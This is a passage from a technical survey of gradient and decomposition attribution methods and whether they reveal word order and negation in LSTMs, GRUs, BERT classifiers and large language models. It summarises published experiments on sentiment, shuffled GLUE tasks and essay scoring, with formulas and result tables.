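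The worked example contains a mild case of this. Integrated gradients gives "good" a score of 0 in "not good", yet a small increase in $g_2$ lowers the output at a rate of 1, so a zero score does not mean that the model is insensitive to the word. The plain gradient measures this sensitivity correctly, and Bilodeau and colleagues proved that it is reliable in general for small enough changes. Their result is little help with word order because reordering words is never a small change.

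Their experiments covered five tabular and three image datasets, with ten neural networks for each. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to guessing in almost all of them. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but on images every method was close to guessing. They did not test text. Their theorem also concerns the worst model in a broad class, so a trained sequence encoder could be far easier to explain than that worst case.

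Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, find a similar limit for the gradient itself. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could behave on a random sample of other inputs more than the prediction alone does. They prove that a gradient is uninformative if all one knows is that the model is differentiable, because altering the function in a tiny region around the input can produce any gradient without changing the outputs on the sample. Gradients become informative if their size and rate of change are limited, or if the model is a polynomial of limited degree with limited coefficients.

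The "not good" model belongs to the favourable kind. Gradient × input gives "not" the score $-c$ in "not good", so a reader who knows that the model has the form $g_1 + g_2(1 - c\,m_1)$ can infer from a score of −2 that $c = 2$. The reader then knows the whole model, including how it uses word order. A reader who doesn't know the form can't tell whether the same map came from this model or from a word list. Whether one map can reveal interactions therefore depends on what the reader already knows about the model. Readers rarely have such knowledge of an LSTM with thousands of weights.

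Günther and colleagues extend their negative results to any finite number of explanations, so the results also limit what comparing maps can show. If the score of "good" changes when the words change places, the model cannot be exactly order-free. But tiny ripples in an otherwise order-free function could cause that change while barely affecting its outputs for real sentences. Their results concern tabular data, but the ripple construction needs only a differentiable function. A comparison of maps is therefore more convincing if the outputs change too.

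*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) provides evidence that additive scores carry some information about interactions. The study made 93,510 pairwise comparisons between models that gave identical predictions on 24 tabular datasets. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the two models' SHAP scores ranked the features substantially differently, with a rank correlation below 0.5. Models of the same type mostly agreed on the ranking, while tree-based models often disagreed with linear ones.

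Thackshanaramana attributes the gap to interactions. In a linear model, the SHAP score of feature $j$ is

$$w_j \, (x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$$

where $w_j$ is its weight and $\mathbb{E}[X_j]$ its average value, and no other feature affects it. In a tree-based model that has learned an interaction, the score also contains a term that depends on the other feature's value. This contradicts the idea that additive scores from a complex model must look like those of an additive model. It doesn't allow a reader to identify the interaction from one set of scores, and the comparison has a limit of its own. Two models that computed the same function everywhere would have the same SHAP scores, so the disagreeing pairs must have differed in their underlying scores or on inputs outside the data.

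*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) also concerns disagreement between equally good models. It proves that when features are collinear, meaning that some are close to linear functions of others, no feature ranking can meet its requirements of faithfulness, stability and completeness all at once. The proof checker Lean has verified the four-line proof. The theorem matters when a trained network's map is used to infer facts about language, because another network that performs just as well may rank the words differently. The theorem still allows a map to be faithful to the network that produced it.

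Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of defining the question precisely and running the model on many altered inputs. They calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to tell whether a model responds to small changes in any of ten features, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%, if there is a known limit on how fast the model's output can change. For word order, the altered inputs are reordered sentences. A sentence of ten different words has 3,628,800 possible orders, but a specific question, such as whether the output changes when "not" moves after "good", may need only a few of them.

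## Negation and contrast in sentiment models

Much of the evidence about attribution maps of trained LSTMs comes from sentiment classification. Counting positive and negative words works for most reviews, but it fails on negation, as in "not worth the time", and on contrast, where "but" turns praise into criticism. In *Beyond Word Importance*, Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) trained an LSTM and a linear bag-of-words model on the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The LSTM classified 87.2% of the reviews correctly and the bag-of-words model 83.2%. The four-point gap roughly measures what the LSTM gains from word order and word interactions together, and a nonlinear bag-of-words model might close part of it. For the many reviews that word counting classifies correctly, an accurate attribution map of the LSTM may look much like a list of positive and negative words.

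### How contextual decomposition works

Contextual decomposition, the method that Murdoch and colleagues introduced, scores a phrase of any length, including a single word. It follows the LSTM through the sentence and splits every state into two parts. The part $\beta$ comes from the chosen phrase alone, and $\gamma$ contains everything that involves other words:

$$c_t = \beta^c_t + \gamma^c_t, \qquad h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t$$

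Both parts start at zero. The LSTM itself stays the same, so the two parts always add up to its actual state.

The gates make the split difficult, because each one applies a nonlinear function to a sum of inputs. The input gate, for example, is

$$i_t = \sigma(U_i x_t + W_i \beta_{t-1} + W_i \gamma_{t-1} + b_i)$$

Contextual decomposition linearises the gate, which means rewriting it as a sum with one term for each input:

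$$i_t = L(U_i x_t) + L(W_i \beta_{t-1}) + L(W_i \gamma_{t-1}) + L(b_i)$$

Here $L(y)$ is the amount that $y$ adds to the result, averaged over the orders in which one could add the inputs. Shapley values use the same kind of average. For a tanh with two inputs, the term for $y_1$ is

$$L(y_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(y_1) + \tanh(y_1 + y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\big]$$

If $y_1 = 1$ and $y_2 = -2$, the terms are 0.48 and −1.24, which add up to $\tanh(-1) = -0.76$.

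The LSTM updates its memory with two products, $f_t \odot c_{t-1}$ and $i_t \odot g_t$. Once every factor is a sum, the method multiplies out the brackets and sorts the resulting cross-terms:

- A product goes to $\beta$ if both factors come from the phrase, or if one comes from the phrase and the other is a constant $b$.
- A product goes to $\gamma$ if either factor involves a word outside the phrase, or if both factors are constants.

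Finally, the method splits $\tanh(c_t)$ in the same way and multiplies both parts by the output gate. Murdoch and colleagues did not split the output gate because doing so brought no improvement. After the last word, the phrase's score for a class is the dot product of $\beta_T$ with that class's output weights.

The sorting rule determines how the method treats negation. When the phrase is "good" alone, any product of "good" with a gate's response to "not" goes to $\gamma$, so the score of "good" leaves out the negation. When the phrase is "not good", the same product goes to $\beta$ and counts toward the phrase's score. In the two-word model where "not" reverses "good", contextual decomposition gives +1 to "good", 0 to "not" and −1 to the phrase. Subtracting the two word scores from the phrase score gives the interaction, −2.

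### Bag-of-words weights as a standard

Murdoch and colleagues first tested the method on single words by calculating the correlation between the words' LSTM scores and their weights in the bag-of-words model. They argued that the weights of a sufficiently accurate bag-of-words model are generally considered a "gold standard" for interpretability, so valid LSTM scores should have a meaningful relationship with them. They ran the same test on Yelp reviews of at most 40 words. The last column of the table shows a separate test on phrases, in which a score of 1 means that a method fully separates positive from negative phrases.

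| Method | Correlation, Stanford | Correlation, Yelp | Separation of opposing phrases, Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.375 | 0.336 | 0.61 |
| Occlusion | 0.510 | 0.358 | 0.58 |
| Cell decomposition | 0.490 | 0.560 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.724 | 0.471 | 0.33 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.758 | 0.520 | 0.74 |

Cell decomposition is an earlier method by Murdoch and Szlam that divides the LSTM's output among the words.

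The low correlation for gradient × input may partly reflect how Murdoch and colleagues calculated it. They differentiated the output probability $p$, and with two classes this multiplies every score in a review by $p(1-p)$. That factor is 0.24 when $p$ is 0.6 but only 0.0099 when $p$ is 0.99, which makes the scores from the more confident prediction about 24 times smaller. This doesn't change the ranking of words within a review, but it lowers the correlation across reviews. For integrated gradients, they removed these differences in scale by dividing each review's scores by the standard deviation of those scores, but they don't describe doing this for gradient × input.

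Arras and colleagues argued in their 2019 comparison that an LSTM that uses word order and context should not be expected to agree with a model that uses neither, so they rejected such agreement as a standard. They raised the same objection to comparisons with phrase labels, because a phrase's label does not reflect the rest of the sentence.

Attribution methods disagree on cases such as "used to be my favorite", a negative phrase from a Yelp review. "Favorite" is strongly positive in the bag-of-words model, with a weight in the 93rd percentile, but the older methods, including gradient × input and occlusion, all scored the word as highly negative or neutral. Contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. Murdoch and colleagues took the older methods' scores for "favorite" as a failure of those methods.

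However, the negative score may correctly measure the word's effect in that context. "Used to be my favorite" is harsher than "used to be my local" because it implies a bigger decline. Suppose a network scores "used to be my favorite" at −2, and at −0.5 when "favorite" is blanked out. Occlusion then gives the word −1.5, the amount it changed the output. The same network could score "my favorite" on its own at +2. Both scores would be accurate, since the first measures the word's effect in the longer phrase and the second measures the sentiment of the shorter phrase.

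The occlusion result supports this reading, because it comes from actually running the network without the word. If the LSTM had treated "favorite" as praise in this phrase, removing it should have made the output more negative. The evidence is not conclusive, since occlusion replaces the word with a zero vector and a neutral score can also come from saturation.

In *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019) explicitly call for a phrase to receive the same score in every sentence, a property they call context independence. In their example, "not interesting", occlusion gives "interesting" a negative score. They want "interesting" to keep the score it has on its own, so that subtracting the separate scores of "not" and "interesting" from the score of the whole phrase leaves the effect of combining them.

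Contextual decomposition doesn't fully have this property, as Jin and colleagues pointed out, because its averages include the rest of the sentence. In the tanh example, an input of 1 from the phrase receives 0.76 if the context contributes nothing, 0.48 if it contributes −2 and 0.40 if it contributes +2. Their alternative is to replace the surrounding words with samples from a language model and to average the effect of removing the phrase:

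$$\phi(p) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}}\big[s(\hat{x}) - s(\hat{x} \setminus p)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the model's score, $\hat{x}$ is the sentence with new words around the phrase $p$, and $\hat{x} \setminus p$ is the same sentence with the phrase masked. Jin and colleagues drew 20 samples and replaced ten neighbouring words. They describe the result as a global explanation that reveals the model's average behaviour. Bag-of-words weights are a reasonable standard for scores of this kind but a poor one for gradients, which describe one word in one sentence.

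Jin and colleagues also measured the correlation with bag-of-words weights, and their results show that a method can do well on it without seeing the sentence. On their Stanford LSTM, feeding the network each word alone gave a correlation of 0.68, against 0.65 for occlusion and 0.62 for contextual decomposition. Murdoch and colleagues had found the last two in the opposite order. On Yelp, feeding in the word alone gave 0.79, contextual decomposition 0.75 and occlusion 0.69. The correlation therefore can't be used to test whether attribution maps capture word order. Perfect agreement would even be evidence that they don't, since the maps would then contain nothing that a word list lacks, but low agreement isn't evidence that they capture context, because random scores would also produce it.

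### Opposing phrases and extracted negations

Murdoch and colleagues then tested whether the methods could find a positive passage in a negative review, or the reverse. One review begins "It's easy to love Robin Tunney" and ends "but it gets harder and harder to understand her choices". Only contextual decomposition marked the opening as positive. To test this systematically, they searched the Stanford data for reviews in which a phrase covering between one third and two thirds of the text had the opposite label to the whole review. They used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic to measure how far apart the scores of the positive and negative phrases were. The statistic is 0 if the distributions show no difference in the expected direction and 1 if they don't overlap.

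Contextual decomposition came first at 0.74, and gradient × input came second at 0.61. Integrated gradients reached only 0.33 and gave 87% of the positive phrases a negative score. Completeness may partly explain this. It requires the scores in a negative review to add up to a negative total, which the method can spread over the praise as well as the criticism.

The gradient methods ranked in the opposite order on single words, where integrated gradients did far better. Agreement with bag-of-words weights therefore did not predict which method would identify opposing phrases. But the phrase test doesn't show that a method captures word order. A bag-of-words model would probably do well on it, because "easy to love" contains a positive word whatever follows "but". A method has to ignore the later contrast to score the opening as positive.

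Another test, on Yelp phrases of up to five words, has the same limitation. Murdoch and colleagues looked for strongly positive phrases, such as "my favorite", inside strongly negative ones, and vice versa. Every method except contextual decomposition gave the positive and negative inner phrases nearly identical scores. They chose the phrases with a linear model of words and short word sequences, so the target was again what a phrase means on its own.

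Their work on negation comes closer to the question of structure. They searched the Stanford training data for phrases of fewer than ten words that began with a negation and continued with a positive or negative part, such as "isn't very interesting" and "isn't a bad film". For each one they calculated

$$\text{interaction} = \text{score}(\text{whole phrase}) - \text{score}(\text{negation}) - \text{score}(\text{negated part})$$

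Contextual decomposition clearly separated the interactions for negated praise from those for negated criticism, and both groups lay at the outer edges of the distribution for all short phrases. Occlusion detected some of the interactions, but the two groups overlapped around zero. The test can't assess gradient × input or integrated gradients, because adding up word scores makes the interaction zero by construction.

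The extracted negations are good evidence that the LSTM learned more than a linear bag-of-words model can, but not that it used word order, since a nonlinear bag-of-words model can also learn negation. Murdoch and colleagues did not compare the phrases with reordered versions. Contextual decomposition, like occlusion, also failed on an order-dependent arithmetic task that Arras and colleagues devised.

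A simpler decomposition appears in *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition*. It treats each step of a recurrent network as keeping a fraction $\alpha_t$ of the old state and adding something new, and it credits a word with whatever part of its addition survives to the end:

$$n_t = h_t - \alpha_t \odot h_{t-1}, \qquad S(x_t) = w \cdot \big( n_t \odot \alpha_{t+1} \odot \cdots \odot \alpha_T \big)$$

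Here $n_t$ is what the network adds at word $t$, and $w$ contains the output weights for the class. For an LSTM, the fraction is an approximation based on the forget and output gates. The word's score depends on earlier words through $h_{t-1}$ and on later words through the product, so it can reflect word order. But the intermediate states cancel, so a phrase's score is still the sum of its words' scores, and the method can't isolate an interaction between them.

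The paper tested the method on 142 texts with two parts joined by "but". Deleting the part that the method scored higher lowered an LSTM's probability for its prediction by 0.318 on average, compared with 0.253 for integrated gradients and 0.199 for gradient × input. On a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM, gradient × input almost matched the new method, at 0.301 against 0.311. Gradient × input therefore varied considerably between two similar networks in how well it identified the decisive part of a contrast.

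### LRP maps of negated phrases

Arras and colleagues examined negation with a bidirectional LSTM trained to sort film reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive. They built two-word and three-word phrases and kept only those that the network classified as intended, to avoid interpreting classifier errors. They then computed LRP scores for the predicted class, using the rule that gives gates no relevance, and averaged them.

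| Phrase type | Class explained | Average LRP scores | Number of phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not good" | negative | not +2.5, good −1.4 | 213 |
| "very good" | very positive | very +1.1, good +4.5 | 347 |
| "very bad" | very negative | very +0.8, bad +4.3 | 173 |
| "not very good" | negative | not +2.74, very −0.34, good −2.00 | 1,745 |

Each word in the table stands for a group of similar words. The "not" group contains "neither", "never", "nobody", "none" and "nor". It leaves out the word "not" because Arras and colleagues kept only negations that the network treated as neutral on their own and that reliably made positive words negative. A score of −1.4 for "good" means that the word counts against the class "negative", so it still acts as a positive word.

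A linear list of word weights could produce any one of these sensible-looking maps. The scores for "very" are more informative because they change with context. The word supports "very positive" in one phrase type and "very negative" in another, and after a negation it counts slightly against "negative", in the same direction as "good". The comparison is not strict, because Arras and colleagues averaged over different sets of phrases and explained different classes.

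The network's behaviour suggests that an attribution map resembling a word list may be accurate in this case. When Arras and colleagues put negations before positive words, the network classified 60% of the phrases as negative, 26% as neutral and 14% as positive. With negations before negative words, it classified 81% as negative, 18% as very negative and 1% as neutral. A linear bag-of-words model with a negative weight for "not" makes the same error. Arras and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the training data, in which some kinds of negation are probably more common than others. Their figures count only changes of class, so negation could still have shifted the scores of "negative" phrases without changing their class.

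Results on full sentences were mixed. The network misclassified "it never fails to engage us" as very negative, and the LRP map suggested that it had ignored "never". It did recognise the negation in "never engages us". Arras and colleagues suspect that the strong sentiment of "fails" outweighed "never" in the longer sentence. Whether a map shows a negation therefore depends on the rest of the sentence as well as on the method.

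Arras and colleagues compared methods by deleting words, so that they didn't have to judge whether the methods' maps look sensible. They took test sentences of at least ten words that the network had classified correctly, removed up to three words in order of relevance, and measured the loss of accuracy. On their scale, 0 is the effect of removing random words and 100 is the effect of removing words in the order given by occlusion scores based on probabilities.

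| Method | Removing the most relevant words first |
|---|---|
| Squared gradient norm | 35 |
| Gradient × input | 66 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 |
| LRP, no relevance to gates | 97 |
| LRP, half the relevance to gates | −3 |

The result for LRP doesn't transfer to plain gradients. LRP equals gradient × input only if $\epsilon$ is zero and the network's only nonlinear parts are ReLU units and max pooling, which passes on the largest of several values. An LSTM uses sigmoid and tanh functions and multiplies signals together, so the two methods give different scores. The gap between 97 and 66 shows that this difference matters in practice. Changing the rule for gates matters even more, since LRP with an equal split did no better than random removal.

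Gradient × input still did much better than chance, so it identified many of the words that the prediction depended on. The test measures only how well a method finds those words. Deleting "dreadful" would hurt a word-counting model too, and a method could score 100 without revealing anything about word order.

### Gradients before and after "not"

Other work examines how a recurrent network's response to a word depends on the network's current state. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) searched for fixed points, states that hardly change when the network receives an empty input. In networks trained on reviews, these points lay roughly along a line. Positive words pushed the state towards one end, negative words pushed it towards the other, and neutral words hardly moved it,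 so the position on the line served as a running total of sentiment.

Around a fixed point $h^*$, they approximated the network by

$$\Delta h_t = J^{\text{rec}} \, \Delta h_{t-1} + J^{\text{inp}} \, x_t$$

where $\Delta h_t$ is the distance from the fixed point. The matrix $J^{\text{rec}}$ contains the derivatives of the new state with respect to the old one, and $J^{\text{inp}}$ contains those with respect to the current word. In this approximation each word has its own effect, and the final state is the sum of these effects. Along the line, an effect lasted for about 1,000 words, far longer than the average Yelp review of about 175, so a word's position hardly mattered.

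Linearising the network around one state therefore produces a model very close to a linear bag-of-words model. It is closer than the Taylor expansion around a sentence, which has separate weights for every position. Maheswaranathan and colleagues concluded that in nearly all cases the networks mainly counted positive and negative words. On IMDB film reviews, their bag-of-words model reached 88.5% accuracy, compared with 88.0% for the best of the four types of recurrent network.

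The single linear version was nevertheless much less accurate than the LSTM, because its error of about 10% for each word accumulated over a document. On Yelp, the LSTM and the GRU also beat the bag-of-words model by about two percentage points. Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspected that an unknown mechanism handled phrases such as "not bad".

In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) identified this mechanism by linearising the network at more than one state. They began with an artificial language in which "extremely" doubled the value of the next word and "not" reversed the values of the next four. A GRU trained on this language responded to both words by moving its state off the line, where it responded differently to the words that followed. The gradient at the new state predicted the effect of the next word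 with about 92% accuracy.

They then turned to a GRU trained on Yelp reviews. Starting from a state $h^*$ on the line, they fed it a word such as "not" to reach a state $h^{\text{not}}$, and measured how the derivatives with respect to the next word had changed:

$$\Delta J = J^{\text{inp}}(h^{\text{not}}) - J^{\text{inp}}(h^*)$$

For a following word $x$, the change in its effect on the output is $w^\top \Delta J \, x$, where $w$ contains the output weights. For 100 strongly positive and 100 strongly negative words, the changes were close to zero after "the". After "extremely", positive words became more positive and negative words more negative. After "not", the effects of positive words shifted toward negative and those of negative words toward positive.

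The quantity $w^\top J^{\text{inp}} x$ is a form of gradient × input. Unlike the usual score, it uses the derivative at an empty input instead of at the word, and the output immediately after the word instead of at the end of the review. No single gradient of this kind contains an interaction, but the difference between two of them measures one, as in the comparison of "quite good" with "not good". Maheswaranathan and Sussillo made this kind of comparison for hundreds of words.

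In this network, the comparison also involves word order. The GRU reads from left to right, so "not" can change the state in which the network reads "good" only if "not" comes first. In "good not", the network has already added the value of "good" to its running total by the time it reads "not". Comparing gradients across contexts can therefore show that the network uses word order, which a single gradient cannot show.

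Maheswaranathan and Sussillo supported the gradient evidence with an intervention. The states after negations and intensifiers differed from the line mainly in two directions, which together accounted for 96.2% of the variation. When they removed a small set of such directions from the state at every step, the network treated "awesome" and "not awesome" alike, and its accuracy on real reviews fell about as far as it does on shuffled ones. Removing random directions barely affected the network. The change in the gradients was therefore part of how the network handled negation.

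The effect of a modifier such as "not" was brief, and the state returned to the line within five to ten words. The network also gave extra weight to words at the beginning and end of a review. Its initial state acted like an intensifier, and each sentiment word had its strongest effect just after the network read it. A word's score can therefore change with its position even when no grammatical relation has changed.

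To check how much of the GRU's advantage these effects explained, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo added them to a bag-of-words model. Each word kept its ordinary weight but received extra weights after any of 400 modifiers, and these decayed exponentially with distance from the modifier. The model also had extra weights for the beginning and end of the review. On Yelp, these additions raised its accuracy from 93.57% to 95.63%, compared with 95.84% for the GRU and 95.05% for an LSTM. The extended model depends on word order but has no representation of phrases or syntax. Most of the GRU's gain over the original bag-of-words model came from local modifiers and position, so an accurate attribution map of the GRU would contain little evidence of deeper structure.

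An LSTM had nearly the same mechanism as the GRU, but a recurrent network without gates did not. That network handled modifiers badly, shuffling the words hardly affected it, and its accuracy of 92.96% was lower than that of the ordinary bag-of-words model. An attribution map that looks like a word list would be faithful to the ungated network.

### Negation in large language models

In large language models, negation also involves more than adding up the effects of words. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou et al., 2026) studies prompts for the model to complete, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". "Not" doesn't make any particular animal more likely, and "amphibian" makes the wrong ones more likely, so adding their separate effects can't produce the right answer.

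They tested six open-weight models on 648 pairs of prompts with and without a negation. The models gave the correct answer the higher score in 92% to 97% of the positive prompts but in only 45% to 58% of the negated ones. Adding the negation shifted the scores towards the correct answer in at least 95% of the pairs, but often too little to change which answer scored higher. Measures based only on the final answer, such as the class counts for negated film-review phrases, can therefore underestimate how much models use negation.

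Zhou and colleagues traced how Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B process negation. Attention first moves information about "not" to the position of the negated word. Middle layers then build a representation of the whole negated phrase, so that "not gas" favours solids and liquids. To a lesser extent, they also suppress the negated word itself. Attention in later layers counteracts this by promoting words that commonly occur with the negated one. Blocking this late attention raised accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5% to 67.8% for Llama and from 45.2% to 65.9% for Mistral.

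Zhou and colleagues used interventions and decoded the models' internal states rather than computing gradient attributions. A gradient attribution score for "not" would combine the word's effects along all the routes by which it influences the output. If those effects oppose each other, the score could be close to zero even though the model has processed the negation.

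## Shuffled sentences: how much word order the models use

If a model does not use word order on a task, an attribution map that resembles a word list is faithful. Shuffling the words and running the model again shows how much the output depends on their order.

### Shuffling the GLUE tasks

In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) tested how shuffling words affects classifiers built on three similar Transformers, BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. They trained the classifiers on tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of English language-understanding tests. For each task, they kept only examples that the classifier got right, in equal numbers for both classes, and shuffled the words of one sentence per example. If a task had two texts, such as a question and a passage, they left the other text intact. Accuracy before shuffling was therefore 100%, and guessing would give 50%.

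Their word-order sensitivity score is

$$s = \frac{100 - p}{100 - b}$$

where $p$ is the accuracy after shuffling and $b$ is the accuracy of guessing, both in percent. A score of 0 means that shuffling costs no accuracy, and a score of 1 means that accuracy falls to chance. The table gives averages over the three types of classifier and ten random shuffles. The last column shows the score when groups of three neighbouring words stay together.

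| Task | What the classifier decides | Accuracy after shuffling | Sensitivity score | Score with groups of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is the sentence grammatically acceptable? | 50.7% | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| RTE | Does the text imply the statement? | 75.7% | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| QQP | Do the two questions ask the same thing? | 83.2% | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| MRPC | Do the two sentences mean the same? | 83.9% | 0.32 | 0.21 |
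| SST-2 | Is the film review positive or negative? | 84.0% | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| QNLI | Does the passage answer the question? | 89.4% | 0.21 | 0.09 |

On five of the six tasks, 75% to 90% of the correct predictions stayed the same after shuffling. Accuracy on CoLA fell to chance because the classifiers reasonably labelled most shuffled sentences unacceptable.

Swapping two nouns, which keeps the grammar intact but often changes the meaning, had even less effect on most tasks. One swap produced the question "How long did Apollo manage the Phillips missions?" A RoBERTa classifier still labeled a passage about Phillips managing Apollo as answering it, with 0.99 confidence.

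The classifiers' average confidence on the five tasks also fell by only about 2%. On a seventh task, where models rate the similarity of two sentences on a scale from 0 to 5, the correlation with human ratings fell only from 0.897 to 0.878.

Pham and colleagues also looked for what the QNLI classifier used instead of order. They found that 15 of the network's 144 attention heads matched words in the question with similar words in the passage. Disabling these heads lowered accuracy from 100% to 75.5%, while disabling 15 random heads lowered it only to 97.0%. Matching "manage" with "managed", for example, is an interaction between words that doesn't need word order.

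### Word scores before and after shuffling

Pham and colleagues tested whether words keep their importance when the words around them are reordered. They applied LIME, which masks random subsets of words, to the RoBERTa classifiers, using 100 examples from each task that the classifier had labelled correctly in all five shuffles. Shuffling lowered the average absolute score per word by 0.036 on CoLA and 0.019 on RTE, and changed it by only about 0.008 on the other four tasks. They concluded that on those four tasks a word contributes almost the same amount whatever the order of the words around it.

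The measurement does not fully support that conclusion, because an average of absolute scores can stay constant while the map changes completely. Suppose "good" scores 0.6 and "film" 0.1 before shuffling, and the two scores swap afterwards. The average is 0.35 both times. A score that flips from +0.6 to −0.6 would not change the average either. Correlating each word's score before shuffling with its score afterwards would have tested the claim more directly.

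The choice of examples also favours stability, because it excludes every example in which one of the five shuffles changed the prediction, and those are the examples where a map had the best chance of showing the use of order. On CoLA, the classifiers labelled most shuffled sentences unacceptable, so the examples that kept the same prediction through all five shuffles must have been mainly sentences that were unacceptable to begin with. The drop of 0.036 may show little more than that removing one word can't repair a scrambled sentence.

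LIME is not a gradient method, so the result need not carry over to gradients. Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, ran a comparable test with integrated gradients on three models that grade school essays: SkipFlow, MANN (a memory network) and a model based on BERT. Shuffling an essay's sentences changed the grade by 10% for SkipFlow, 2% for MANN and 3% for the BERT model, and the attributions by less than 0.002%. Shuffling individual words gave similar results. Two expert raters agreed that the shuffled essays deserved lower grades. Singla and colleagues concluded that the three networks had essentially become bag-of-words models.

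The figure of 0.002% is weak evidence if it averages positive and negative changes. Integrated gradients add up to the essay's grade, so when the grade hardly changes, the average change per word must be close to zero, however much the attributions of individual words rise or fall. An earlier study of SkipFlow and MANN, *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat!* (2020), avoids this problem by counting the words whose attribution changed, which averaged two per essay for SkipFlow and none for MANN. The SkipFlow result is puzzling because Singla and colleagues also report that this model gave no attribution to anything after the first 30% of an essay. Moving sentences into and out of that part should have changed the attributions of many words.

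Stable word scores can also hide differences in how models use order. *Order-sensitive Shapley Values for Evaluating Conceptual Soundness of NLP Models* (Lu and Datta, 2022) treats a sentence of $n$ words as $2n$ features, one for the presence of each word and one for its position. To remove a position feature, the method lets that word change places with other words whose position features are also missing. Ordinary Shapley values never move the words, which amounts to giving every position a score of zero.

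Lu and Datta applied this to HANS, a test set with pairs such as "The doctors visited the lawyers" and "The lawyers visited the doctors". The first sentence doesn't imply the second, but a model that relies on shared words will predict that it does. They compared a BERT classifier with two retrained versions. One was trained with extra examples containing inverted sentences, and the other had additional training on examples that a bag-of-words model couldn't learn. Positive scores in the table count towards "implies", which is the wrong answer for the pairs used in the two score columns.

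| Model | Total score of words | Total score of positions | Accuracy on HANS | Accuracy on identical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | +1.01 | −0.60 | 58% | 100% |
| Trained on inverted sentences | +0.36 | −0.58 | 67% | 64% |
| Trained on examples hard for a bag-of-words model | +0.37 | −0.69 | 72% | 94% |

Lu and Datta summarise the original model as using only the occurrence of words. However, its positions score −0.60, so word order did count against the wrong answer, but the shared words outweighed it. Training on inverted sentences reduced the effect of shared words but did not change the effect of order. The resulting model often denied that a sentence implies itself, as the last column shows. For pairs with swapped nouns, the two retrained models had identical ordinary Shapley values, so someone who saw only those values would have thought both models had overcome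 the problem in the same way.

### When the words give away their order

A prediction can survive shuffling even if the model cares about order, because the words often reveal how they belong together. "Is chasing two balls the cat" has only one sensible reading. Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy (2024), in *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?*, measured how far this holds for a sentence $s$ and its scrambled version $t$ with the pointwise mutual information

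$$\mathrm{pmi}(s; t) = \log_2 \frac{q(s \mid t)}{p(s)}$$

Here $p(s)$ is the probability that a language model assigns to the sentence, and $q(s \mid t)$ is the probability that a second model, trained to unscramble sentences, assigns to it given the scrambled words. A high value means that the order is easy to recover and therefore redundant. In a check, the unscrambling model restored 94.8% of sentences like "Sam throws the rock", where only one noun can be the subject. It restored 50.6% of sentences like "Sam beats John", about what it would get by guessing the subject.

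They then scrambled examples from seven tasks that RoBERTa had answered correctly. RoBERTa tended to keep its answer more often when the order was easier to recover, but the evidence for this effect across all tasks is only moderate (estimate 1.87, interval −0.09 to 3.67). On SST-2 and MRPC, RoBERTa nearly always kept its answer, whether or not the order was recoverable. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, and COPA, which asks which of two statements fits a premise, consistency fell steeply as the order became harder to recover. On RTE, consistency approached chance.

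Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues (2021), in *Studying word order through iterative shuffling*, distinguished the information that word order carries from the model's need for ordered input. They scrambled the test sentences, then put the words back in order with a search procedure that cuts a sentence into pieces and rearranges them, keeping any change that makes the sentence more probable under the language model GPT-2. They then gave BERT classifiers trained on normal text the sentences in their original, scrambled and reconstructed orders.

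| Task | Original order | Random order | Reconstructed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (accuracy) | 83.7% | 65.5% | 79.4% |
| QNLI (accuracy) | 90.7% | 74.8% | 86.4% |
| RTE (accuracy) | 64.8% | 56.5% | 64.8% |
| SST-2 (accuracy) | 91.9% | 80.7% | 86.0% |
| CoLA (correlation) | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.39 |

MNLI is a larger dataset similar to RTE, in which the model classifies whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Random order lowered BERT's accuracy by 8 to 18 percentage points on the first four tasks, so BERT uses order on them. Reconstruction recovered much of the loss, and all of it on RTE, so the order added little information that the words didn't already contain.

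The search procedure and BERT together are effectively a nonlinear bag-of-words model, because they receive only the words, not their order. Their attribution maps would therefore not be affected by the original word order, but no single list of word weights would fit all the maps, because each word's effect depends on the sentence that the search builds.

Other tasks depend much more on word order. When Whitammer and colleagues put the seven words before a gap in random order, GPT-2's perplexity on the next word rose from 30.1 to 177.1. When GPT-2 instead weighted each possible order by its probability, perplexity was 35.1. The order of more distant words matters too. *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?* (2021) estimates that shuffling all the words in a stretch of context removes 41% of its usable information at medium range and 84% at long range. If groups of three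 words stay together, the losses are 31% and 50%.

Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, found that a variety of language-understanding tasks outside GLUE require word order information, often more than models can learn through fine-tuning. They also partly explained why models pretrained on shuffled text had done surprisingly well on GLUE. Earlier researchers had shuffled whole words before splitting them into the smaller units that the models process, so the pieces of each word stayed in sequence and the models could still learn something about order from them.

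### Current large language models

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, repeated experiments of this kind with eight large language models. They report the share of above-chance performance that a model retains,

$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{pert}} - c}{s_{\text{clean}} - c}$$

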